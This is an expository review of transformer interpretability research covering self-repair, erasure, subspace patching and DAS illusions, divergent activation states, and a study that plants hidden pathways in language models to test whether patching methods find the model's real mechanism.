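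A single neuron can contribute noticeably to self-repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet the most helpful one restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The most helpful neurons vary with the text. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons shift slightly in both directions and largely cancel out, so the gains from the few most helpful neurons can add up to more than the layer's total repair.

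### How erasure distorts direct-effect readings

Erasure can mislead researchers even when they ablate nothing. *Direct logit attribution*, a common way to find a component's direct effect, applies the unembedding to the component's output. Reading the result as the component's contribution to the prediction assumes that its output survives to the end of the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output mostly doesn't survive. The head is in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer trained on web text and Python code.

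They measured how much of an output b is present in a stream a with the *projection ratio*:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if the stream contains all of b and 0 if it contains none. For head 0.2, it was close to 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2, the median over 300 text samples was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled a median of 90.7% of head 0.2's output.

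To check that these six heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the information the six heads copy, while leaving it in the stream for everything else. The ratio after layer 2's attention heads then stayed at 0.91. The cancellation therefore depends on the heads reading that output, as the definition of erasure requires. Janiak and colleagues don't identify what the model uses the output for before layer 2 removes it.

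Direct logit attribution attributes everything head 0.2 wrote to that head, and the cancellation to the six other heads. Janiak and colleagues compared these two attributed effects for the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 text samples. The effects were strongly anti-correlated (r = −0.702), and the six heads removed about 61% of head 0.2's apparent effect on average.

To show how this could mislead someone, Janiak and colleagues found tokens that head 0.2's output happens to promote and wrote four prompts that make those tokens the natural next word. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and direct logit attribution assigns part of that difference to head 0.2. When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the head's attribution stayed the same, so the head wasn't using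 the sentence about the cupboard. The same swap drastically changed the attributions for the heads with the largest direct effects on these prompts.

They chose the prompts to expose the problem and studied one head in a very small model, so their results provide little evidence about how often such errors occur. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers would catch this error, as would patching the head's input to see whether the head's apparent contribution depends on that input.

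### The iterative inference hypothesis

Nothing removes a model's heads in normal use, so it is odd that training produces replacements for them. Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible reason, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, the residual stream carries a prediction of the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the error. Several heads at different depths can do the same job, such as copying a name. The first of these heads to act also writes a signal to the stream that the job is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal is missing, and a later head does the job.

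The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this description. On ordinary text, they sometimes copy names without any ablation. In the name-completion task, they also start copying names when they receive the residual stream as it was just before the name movers write to it.

Rushing and Nanda also looked for the "done" signal by adding a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads. For one head in GPT-2 medium, this reduced the head's direct effect, and adding more of the output reduced it further, as expected if the output acts as a "done" signal. But other heads became stronger when they received their own output, which a "done" signal wouldn't explain.

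Some evidence counts against the hypothesis as a general account. Induction heads and previous-token heads didn't seem to be repaired, although this is only an informal observation. Some circuits also have stages that depend on particular earlier heads, and a later layer can't easily redo such a stage. Rushing and Nanda suggest that only some tasks work iteratively. The hypothesis isn't needed to explain repair by rescaling, which follows from the arithmetic of normalisation.

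### Newer and larger models

Two 2026 studies extend parts of the original results from 2023 and 2024 to newer or larger models, but neither repeats Rushing and Nanda's head-by-head measurement on ordinary text.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the name-completion task to see how repair changes with model size. They ablated heads that copy the correct name and divided the resulting repair by source. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten of these heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.14 from normalisation, and 0.51 from changes in all other components.

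They then removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits from each of six Pythia models. To see which responses mattered, they repeated the test while freezing backup heads, or both backup and copy-suppressing heads, at their intact outputs. The table shows how much the logit difference fell. A negative number means the model's preference for the correct name grew.

| Pythia size | Direct contribution removed | Fall, nothing frozen | Fall, backups frozen | Fall, both frozen |
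|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repair the damage completely, but in the three larger ones more than half of it reaches the output. One reason is that larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy suppression removes about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference. In the intact 12B model, it removes 0.2 logits, or about 5%.

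Backup heads still matter in the 12B model, since freezing them adds 0.30 to the loss. Yet after the ablation, the remaining heads outside the copy-suppressing group together add only 0.07 to the logit difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads may respond in the opposite direction and cancel much of the backup heads' contribution, but they haven't tested this. Self-repair evidently doesn't have to grow with model size, at least in this task and model family.

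They also found compensation when they damaged heads without removing them. In Pythia-410M, they rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

The closest newer evidence on ordinary text concerns erasure. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between what adjacent layers wrote averaged about −0.2 and sometimes reached −0.4. Vectors written by layers further apart were mostly unrelated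 or positively aligned.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether each layer responds to the one before it by changing the strength of a layer's output in the next layer's input. As they made the output stronger, the next layer opposed it more, almost linearly. When they removed it, the next layer could switch to writing in the same direction as the missing output, most clearly in early layers. This resembles the Hydra effect, but the experiment measured the direction of a layer's output, not how much of the correct token's logit was recovered.

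The cancellation is also selective. The next layer tends to cancel some of the strongest parts of a layer's output completely and reinforce others. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next uses context to reject the wrong ones, but they haven't tested this directly. The timing is evidence against the idea that the cancellation mainly frees space in the residual stream, because a layer that immediately erases the previous layer's output leaves little opportunity to use it. In gelu-4l, by contrast, the erased output lasted through another full layer.

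Patrawala and colleagues didn't find systematic cancellation between adjacent layers in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Such cancellation therefore can't explain the self-repair in GPT-2 small, even though individual heads in that model suppress what earlier heads have written.

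## Subspace patching that activates a dormant direction

While self-repair can hide a component's importance, patching can make a component that plays no part in a task appear to carry the answer. This can happen when a patch replaces only part of an activation, because the mixture of old and new parts may be a state the network never reaches on its own.

### Patching along one direction

Patching a whole component is often too coarse. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a single fact, such as which of two names came first, may take up only one direction in that space. *Subspace patching* replaces the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. Let v be a direction of length 1, b the activation in the run we want to change, and a the activation from another input. The patched activation is

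b + (v · a − v · b) v

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along v, and the patch gives b the extent that a has.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns which direction to patch. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task, with variables such as "which name came first". DAS then looks for a linear transformation of the activations in which a few coordinates behave like one of those variables. At each training step, it copies those coordinates from one input's activation into another's, runs the rest of the network, and adjusts the transformation to bring the output closer to what the causal model predicts for the variable's new value. The network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is *interchange intervention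 accuracy*, the share of new patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

This training favors any direction that produces the right output, even if the network doesn't normally use it. A patch along v can change the answer only if the two inputs' activations differ along v and later computation responds to that difference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is *disconnected*, meaning that activations vary along it but nothing later responds to it. The other is *dormant*, meaning that later layers would respond to changes along it but activations barely vary along it across inputs. A direction halfway between them varies with the input and affects the output.

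### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that outputs whatever number it receives. It passes the input x to three hidden units with weights (1, 0, 1) and computes the output y with weights (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Unit h₁ varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, so it is disconnected. Unit h₂ has an output weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant. Unit h₃ carries the value.

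Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

1. The first state extends 1/√2 along this direction and the second extends 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying the direction by 4/√2 gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives the patched state (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

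The table compares this with other patches between the same two runs.

| Patched part | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (h₁ − h₂)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along (h₁ + h₂)/√2 changes the output exactly as patching h₃ does, even though h₃ keeps its old value. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁. The patch adds half of that difference to h₂, and the output weight of 2 doubles it. No input could produce the resulting state (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is zero on every input. Unit h₂ is therefore a *hidden pathway*, a route to the output that natural inputs don't use but an artificial state can activate.

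### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the name-completion circuit. Heads in layers 7 and 8 produce the signal that makes the name movers attend less to "John". This signal mostly encodes position, meaning whether the name to avoid is the first or the second. The layer 8 MLP sits between these heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

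Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the final token. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model favor "John". The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that did not appear in training. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name; a 100% drop means the model no longer favors the right name on average.

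| Patched part | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference for the right name. Patching the entire MLP, which also replaces everything along that direction, slightly raised it. The three-unit network behaves much the same way if h₁ and h₂ stand for the MLP and h₃ for the residual stream. Patching both h₁ and h₂ in full doesn't change the output, but patching only the direction halfway between them does.

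The third row tests whether the network normally sends the signal along the learned direction. The MLP affects the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns its 3,072 neuron values into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron values therefore have no effect on anything later, and together they form the matrix's *null space*. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lies in the null space and patched again along the rest. If the network normally uses the learned direction, removing that part should have little effect. It eliminated most of the patch's effect in the MLP but little of it in the residual stream. The residual-stream test is only approximate because every direction there can affect at least one later head, so they instead removed the part that doesn't affect where the three name movers attend.

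They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's input includes the signal between those components, so its neuron values vary with that signal, and its output matrix can write in the direction that the later component reads.

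They also found such directions in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, where a patch could change the answer to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They showed that these patches are closely related to a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

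### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first show that the diagnostic can rule out the true carrier. In the three-unit network, the output ignores any change along (0, −1, 2), since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The direction of h₃ therefore splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects it. With only the second part, the patch from 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect, so h₃ would also count as an illusion.

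This result depends on scaling. If we shorten (h₁ + h₂)/√2 in the same way, it keeps 40% of its effect, so the wrong direction scores higher than the right one. If we instead rescale each remaining part to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both directions keep their full effect. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' expectation that rescaling would make h₃ look worse. Because the network has a single output, it responds to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and any direction that affects the output becomes that one once its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled. The test can't be used to identify h₃ in this network under either scaling. GPT-2's MLP writes 768 numbers, so different directions need not become the same one there, and the residual-stream direction passed a version of the test. Failing the test is therefore evidence against a direction, but not proof that it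 is spurious.

Wu and colleagues also give a general reason for caution. Inputs make activations vary in certain directions, and nothing in training forces that variation out of the null space of the next matrix, so even a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues also disagree about how much the MLP patch achieved. It made the wrong name more likely than the right one in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues take this to mean that DAS found nothing relevant. In their own rerun, the accuracy was about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They point out that a logit difference can halve when the probability of an answer moves only from 50.5% to 50.25%. But on these sentences the model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, so removing almost half the logit difference is a substantial change. Makelov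 and colleagues add that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three components with effects this large would be enough to reverse the answer.

The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to dismiss, because DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and each direction was tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the second answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

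Even if the effect is real, it has two possible interpretations. The patch may activate a dormant direction, h₂, or it may change only one of two active signals that otherwise always cancel. In the three-unit network, those signals would be (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which raises the output by 4, and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues accept that the mathematics allows the second interpretation, but they think it unlikely in GPT-2, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare and because it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating heads took part in the task. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure in the network.

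The two positions conflict less than the word "illusion" suggests. Makelov and colleagues show that a successful patch along a learned direction doesn't establish *active* influence, because a direction the network never uses can give the same result. Wu and colleagues show that a direction can't be dismissed just because part of it is disconnected. A dormant direction that changes the answer when activated has *latent* influence, but the patch doesn't show that any natural input could activate it.

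### When a patched state leaves the natural range

Grant and colleagues show that patching often produces *divergent* states, which lie outside the range that real inputs produce. A state such as (3, 2, 1) is an extreme case. Suppose that all the states that real inputs produce for one class lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. If we take the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. With enough patches, this happens for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

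They also measured divergence in Llama-family models under three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and a variant of DAS. With all three, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. The shift may be harmless, so this doesn't invalidate the methods. If the shift lies in the null space of the next matrix, that matrix gives the same output as before. Similarly, if later layers respond only to the sign of each value, a patch can create an unnatural combination of values without affecting the result. But a shift that leaves the final output unchanged can still change the steps in between, which may be a problem for claims about the computation inside those layers.

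A small network shows how a divergent state can mislead. Three ReLU units each receive the same four-number state and output zero whenever their input is negative. The network assigns the state to class A if the sum of their outputs is positive, and to class B otherwise. Natural class-A states activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and natural class-B states activate none of the three. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the classes to each of the two class-B states, and both become class A. One now activates unit 1, as some natural class-A states do. The other activates only unit 3, which no natural state activates, and its outputs sum to 0.5. Someone who looked only at the classifications would count both as successes and miss the difference in how they were produced.

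A divergent state can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, along with a number that represents the context. The patched state that activates unit 3 gives class A when the context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above 0.75. No natural state gives class C unless the value is above 1. Tests at low context values wouldn't reveal the problem, and testing every context is not feasible.

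As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the same variable values. When they applied it to a variant of DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving the term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the term alone brought patched states closer to natural ones, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions learned this way also worked better on classes absent from training. Keeping patched states close to natural ones makes them less likely to activate a hidden pathway but can't rule it out, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

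### How training inflates a learned effect

In the GPT-2 results above, the learned direction changed the answer more than the whole activation did in both locations. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why this is common. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, patching the whole state changes the output by w · Δ, and patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

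(w · d)(d · Δ)

If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together have an opposing effect.

The three-unit network is linear, so the rule is exact there. With Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1), the effects of (h₁ + h₂)/√2, (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and h₃ are 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the whole-state effect of 4. But none of these is the direction with the largest effect. That direction lies halfway between w and Δ, and its effect is

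½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖) = ½ (4 + √5 × √32) ≈ 8.3

Patching along this direction would give an output of about 9.3, even though the source input gives only 5. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect would score this direction higher than h₃.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which behaves much like such an objective because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer until that answer is almost certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested what happens when only the objective changes. They worked first at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as changing the whole input, so the network can't have passed on any larger effect from the input. With cross-entropy, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, across fourteen models of up to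 32 billion parameters. In the median case, the effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead, the result was typically within about 3% of it.

They then tested 18,221 locations inside six smaller models. Cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of these. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though patching the whole state had no detectable positive effect, either alone or in combination with one other part of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the layer-8 MLP. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Holding later attention patterns fixed reduced their combined size by about three quarters, so many of the learned directions seem to work by making later heads attend to a position they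 would otherwise mostly ignore.

A direction can be correct even if its effect is inflated. Makelov and colleagues regard their residual-stream direction as faithful to the model, yet patching it also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). Comparing the two numbers shows how much of an effect the network produces itself, so Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned one. Inside the network, the comparison can miss a signal that the model spreads over three or more parts of a sentence. It also can't establish whether an ordinary input could ever open the extra routes, a question they leave unresolved. Researchers have no independent record of a trained model's true mechanism to check a direction against, so some have turned to models in which they planted a hidden pathway themselves.

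## Planted hidden pathways as a test with a known answer

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September preprint, Liu and Chen (2026) add hidden pathways to pretrained language models. The pathways never switch on for the unpatched test prompts, so they play no part in how the model normally answers them. If a patch gives the expected answer only while a pathway is present, it has worked by a route the model doesn't naturally use on those prompts. Because Liu and Chen know the right verdict in these cases, they can use them to check a proposed test for harmful divergence, which Grant and colleagues had no general way to recognize.

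Another option is to build a model whose whole circuit is known in advance. Tracr, for example, is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, and researchers use the results to test circuit-finding methods. But Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that these models lack something real transformers have. They measured *interaction*, meaning how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the model runs on input x while one component keeps its value from input m. For a clean input and a corrupted one, the interaction is

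Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

This interaction is zero if swapping the component's value makes the same difference in both runs. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, it was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs, mainly because the compiler gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream. In real transformers, interaction can change how components rank. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 medium on the name-completion task by their effect in the clean run and again by their effect in the corrupted run. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15.

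A unit with a threshold is an extreme case of interaction, since the same change in input has no effect in one state and a large effect in another. A compiled model is therefore a poor place to test for hidden pathways. Liu and Chen plant the pathways in a pretrained model, which preserves its natural interactions, but they know the ground truth only for the parts they added.

### How the pathways work

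The experiments use GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks each have two possible answers. In the gender task, the answer depends on the gender of the sentence's subject. In the subject–verb agreement task, it depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, as with "is" and "are". Liu and Chen patch the model at one layer, at either the subject's token or the final token, and plant 24 units two or four layers later.

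A planted unit measures how far the model's state extends along a chosen direction, and it outputs zero until that reading passes a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold beyond the readings that the benchmark prompts naturally produce. The pathway then changes the logit difference by 3 for every standard deviation the reading is past the threshold, using the standard deviation of the natural readings. For example, if the threshold is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a patch that moves the reading to 3.9 does not activate the pathway, while one that moves it to 4.5 shifts the logit difference by 3. In each run, Liu and Chen also check that planting the pathways has not changed any of the model's decisions on unpatched prompts.

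The pathways come in four families:

- *Silent* pathways use units that are inactive on all the natural prompts, like h₂ in the three-unit network.
- *Hijack* pathways use neurons that are already active on natural prompts and push them beyond their usual values.
- *Distributed* pathways spread the signal over a larger group of neurons, and some of these still leave their usual range.
- *In-range* pathways keep every neuron within its usual range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

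Liu and Chen label each patch by repeating it with the pathways switched off. They call a patch a *wrong-mechanism success* if it produces the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off. They call it *pathway-dominated* if the planted pathway supplies more than half of the margin, which is the logit difference in favor of the chosen answer. A patch can be pathway-dominated without being a wrong-mechanism success. For example, if the margin is 2.0 with the pathway on and 0.8 with it off, the pathway supplied 60% of the margin, but the model would have given the same answer without it.

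### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

In an unmodified model, no one knows which pathways to switch off. Liu and Chen therefore propose *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), a test that doesn't need this information. It compares how neurons after the patched layer behave with how they behave in natural runs that end in the same answer.

1. Run the model on unpatched prompts and group the runs by the answer the model gives. For each downstream MLP neuron at the final token, record the range of its values in each group, leaving out the extremes.
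2. Run the patched model and record its answer and its margin.
3. Repeat the patched run, but clamp the neurons to the range for that answer. A neuron that would go above its range takes the highest value in it, and one that would go below takes the lowest.
4. Subtract the new margin from the old one, and divide the result by the model's median margin in natural runs.

A score of 0 means the decision didn't depend on any neuron leaving its range. A score above 1 means out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin.

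In an invented example, a patch makes the model answer "are" instead of "is", and the median natural margin is 2.0. Neuron p adds 1.0 to the margin per unit of activity, and neuron q adds 0.8. In natural runs that end in "are", p ranges from 0 to 1 and q from 0 to 2. The rest of the model still favors "is" by 3.0.

| Run | p | q | Margin for "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 + 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.8 |
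| Patched and clamped | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 + 1.6 − 3.0 = −0.6 |

The clamp lowers the margin by 2.4, so the score is 2.4 / 2.0 = 1.2. Without the unnatural activity in q, the model would have answered "is".

In another example, two other neurons, u and v, each range from 0 to 1 but always add up to 1 in natural runs. A later unit adds 3 × (u + v − 1) to the margin, which is zero for every natural combination. If a patch sets both neurons to 0.9, the unit adds 2.4. Both neurons are still within their ranges, so the clamp changes nothing and the score is 0. The in-range family creates this situation.

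Liu and Chen therefore also tried replacing the downstream activity with the nearest combination that fits the natural pattern. In this example, this moves (0.9, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5), which removes all of the 2.4 and brings the score back to 1.2. One version of this projection uses the pattern of all natural runs with the same answer, and another uses only nearby natural states.

### Which tests find the wrong mechanism?

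The simplest way to look for a harmful patch is to measure how unnatural the patched activation is. Liu and Chen tried its distance from the nearest natural activations and its distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural ones (local PCA). They then measured how well each distance separated wrong-mechanism successes from other successes, using the AUC described earlier, where 0.5 is chance.

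On the gender task, both distances had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every family. These are below chance (0.5), so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On subject–verb agreement, the AUCs were again below chance in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and near chance in the Pythia models.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Across all patches, including those that failed, the same distances separate pathway-dominated patches from the rest with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 for the silent, hijack and distributed families. They no longer do so among successful patches, which are the ones a researcher would use as evidence.

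Clamping works much better. Among successful patches, the range-clamping score reached an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijack and distributed pathways on all four models. Measuring only how unusual the downstream activity is gave 0.57 to 0.94, so it helps to check whether the decision depends on that activity. A version of clamping that silences only neurons with no natural activity did well on silent pathways in most cases, but scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on hijack and distributed ones.

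These high scores are weak evidence of how the test would perform on an unknown pathway, because Liu and Chen designed the silent, hijack and distributed families so that individual units leave their range, which is what the test looks for. They describe these families as sanity checks.

The in-range family is harder. Range clamping scored 0.59 to 0.70 on both tasks in the Pythia models and on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, it was near chance in GPT-2 (0.54) and below chance in Qwen2.5-7B (0.39). The projection based on nearby states raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and to 0.85 on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but it raised the gender scores only to 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. No method Liu and Chen tried reliably beat chance for in-range pathways on Qwen2.5-7B's gender task, although only 6 of the 24 setups there had enough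 wrong-mechanism successes to score.

The results for any single setup are unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 setup with the same code on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successful patches to 66 of 853, and the AUC of range clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore relied on averages over many setups, and they repeated the experiments on the three larger models with three random seeds. Clamping still outperformed local PCA in all of these comparisons for the silent, hijack and distributed families.

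### What DAS learns when a shortcut exists

The planted pathways also let researchers measure how often a learned direction works through a route the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained the pathways and measured the share of its successes that were pathway-dominated. The second and fourth columns give the lowest and highest averages across the silent, hijack and distributed families.

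| Model | Gender, silent to distributed | Gender, in-range | Agreement, silent to distributed | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes ran mostly through planted pathways, except when the pathways were in-range. The usual DAS score counts all of these as correct. DAS training evidently favors a planted route that is easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

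The agreement task shows that this doesn't always happen. GPT-2 has a strong natural signal for whether the subject is singular or plural, and DAS rarely used the planted pathways. It used them more often in the larger models. The shares also depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways, so we can't treat them as estimates for ordinary models.

A sound direction can also have this problem if the patch pushes too far along it. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had learned in the unmodified model, added the pathways, and applied the directions at more than normal strength. On the gender task, 31% to 77% of the successes were pathway-dominated, again excluding the in-range family. DAS couldn't have learned to use the pathways, because they didn't exist during training.

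To imitate the case that Makelov and colleagues warned about, Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the model's main signal by excluding the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most and the direction that DAS had learned in the unmodified model. This *restricted DAS* still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the gender examples with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. Between 76% and 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated, compared with only 20% to 51% of successes on the agreement task in the Pythia models. The agreement figure is probably lower because part of the natural signal lies outside the 32 excluded directions.

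Liu and Chen could prevent most of the misleading successes in GPT-2, when the natural signal was available, by adding a training penalty for downstream MLP activity that differs from the pattern in natural runs with the target answer. With this penalty, unrestricted DAS succeeded on 87% to 89% of gender examples, compared with 94% to 98% without it. The pathway-dominated share fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

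The penalty helped much less with restricted DAS. It lowered the success rate, for example from 66% to 17% in the hijack family. But on the gender task, between 92% and 100% of the remaining successes in the silent, hijack and distributed families were still pathway-dominated. So a researcher who has excluded the real signal can't rely on the penalty to reject the substitutes.

### Looking for the same pattern in unmodified models

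The clamping test doesn't need planted pathways, so Liu and Chen also ran it on the original models. They included the name-completion task for every model except Pythia-1.4B, and counted the successful patches whose range-clamping score was above 1.

Such cases almost never occurred with the standard methods: full patches, patches that add the average difference between two classes, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions. Their share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in the averaged results for Qwen2.5-7B.

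Restricted DAS gave no such cases in GPT-2 or the Pythia models either, even when it often succeeded. In Pythia-6.9B, when Liu and Chen excluded only the most variable direction and the learned DAS direction, restricted DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes scored above 1. Success outside the excluded directions therefore doesn't establish that there is a hidden pathway, because the natural signal may extend beyond those directions.

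Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes (32%) scored above 1 when Liu and Chen excluded one high-variance direction, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when they excluded four. The two experiments used the same sites and random seeds, so they don't independently confirm each other. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these scores above 1 came from patches at the final token after layer 20, and some reached about 6. Full patches at the same place produced no scores above 1, and unrestricted DAS produced 2 in 808.

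The test that silences normally inactive neurons did not give a score above 1 in any of these cases. The patches therefore seem to push ordinary neurons beyond their usual values, as the hijack pathways do. About two thirds of the cases also scored above 1 when Liu and Chen projected the downstream activity onto the overall natural pattern, and about half did when they used only nearby states.

Measured by local PCA, the activations from partial patches were also 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as those from full patches. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only a full patch inserts a complete activation from a real input.

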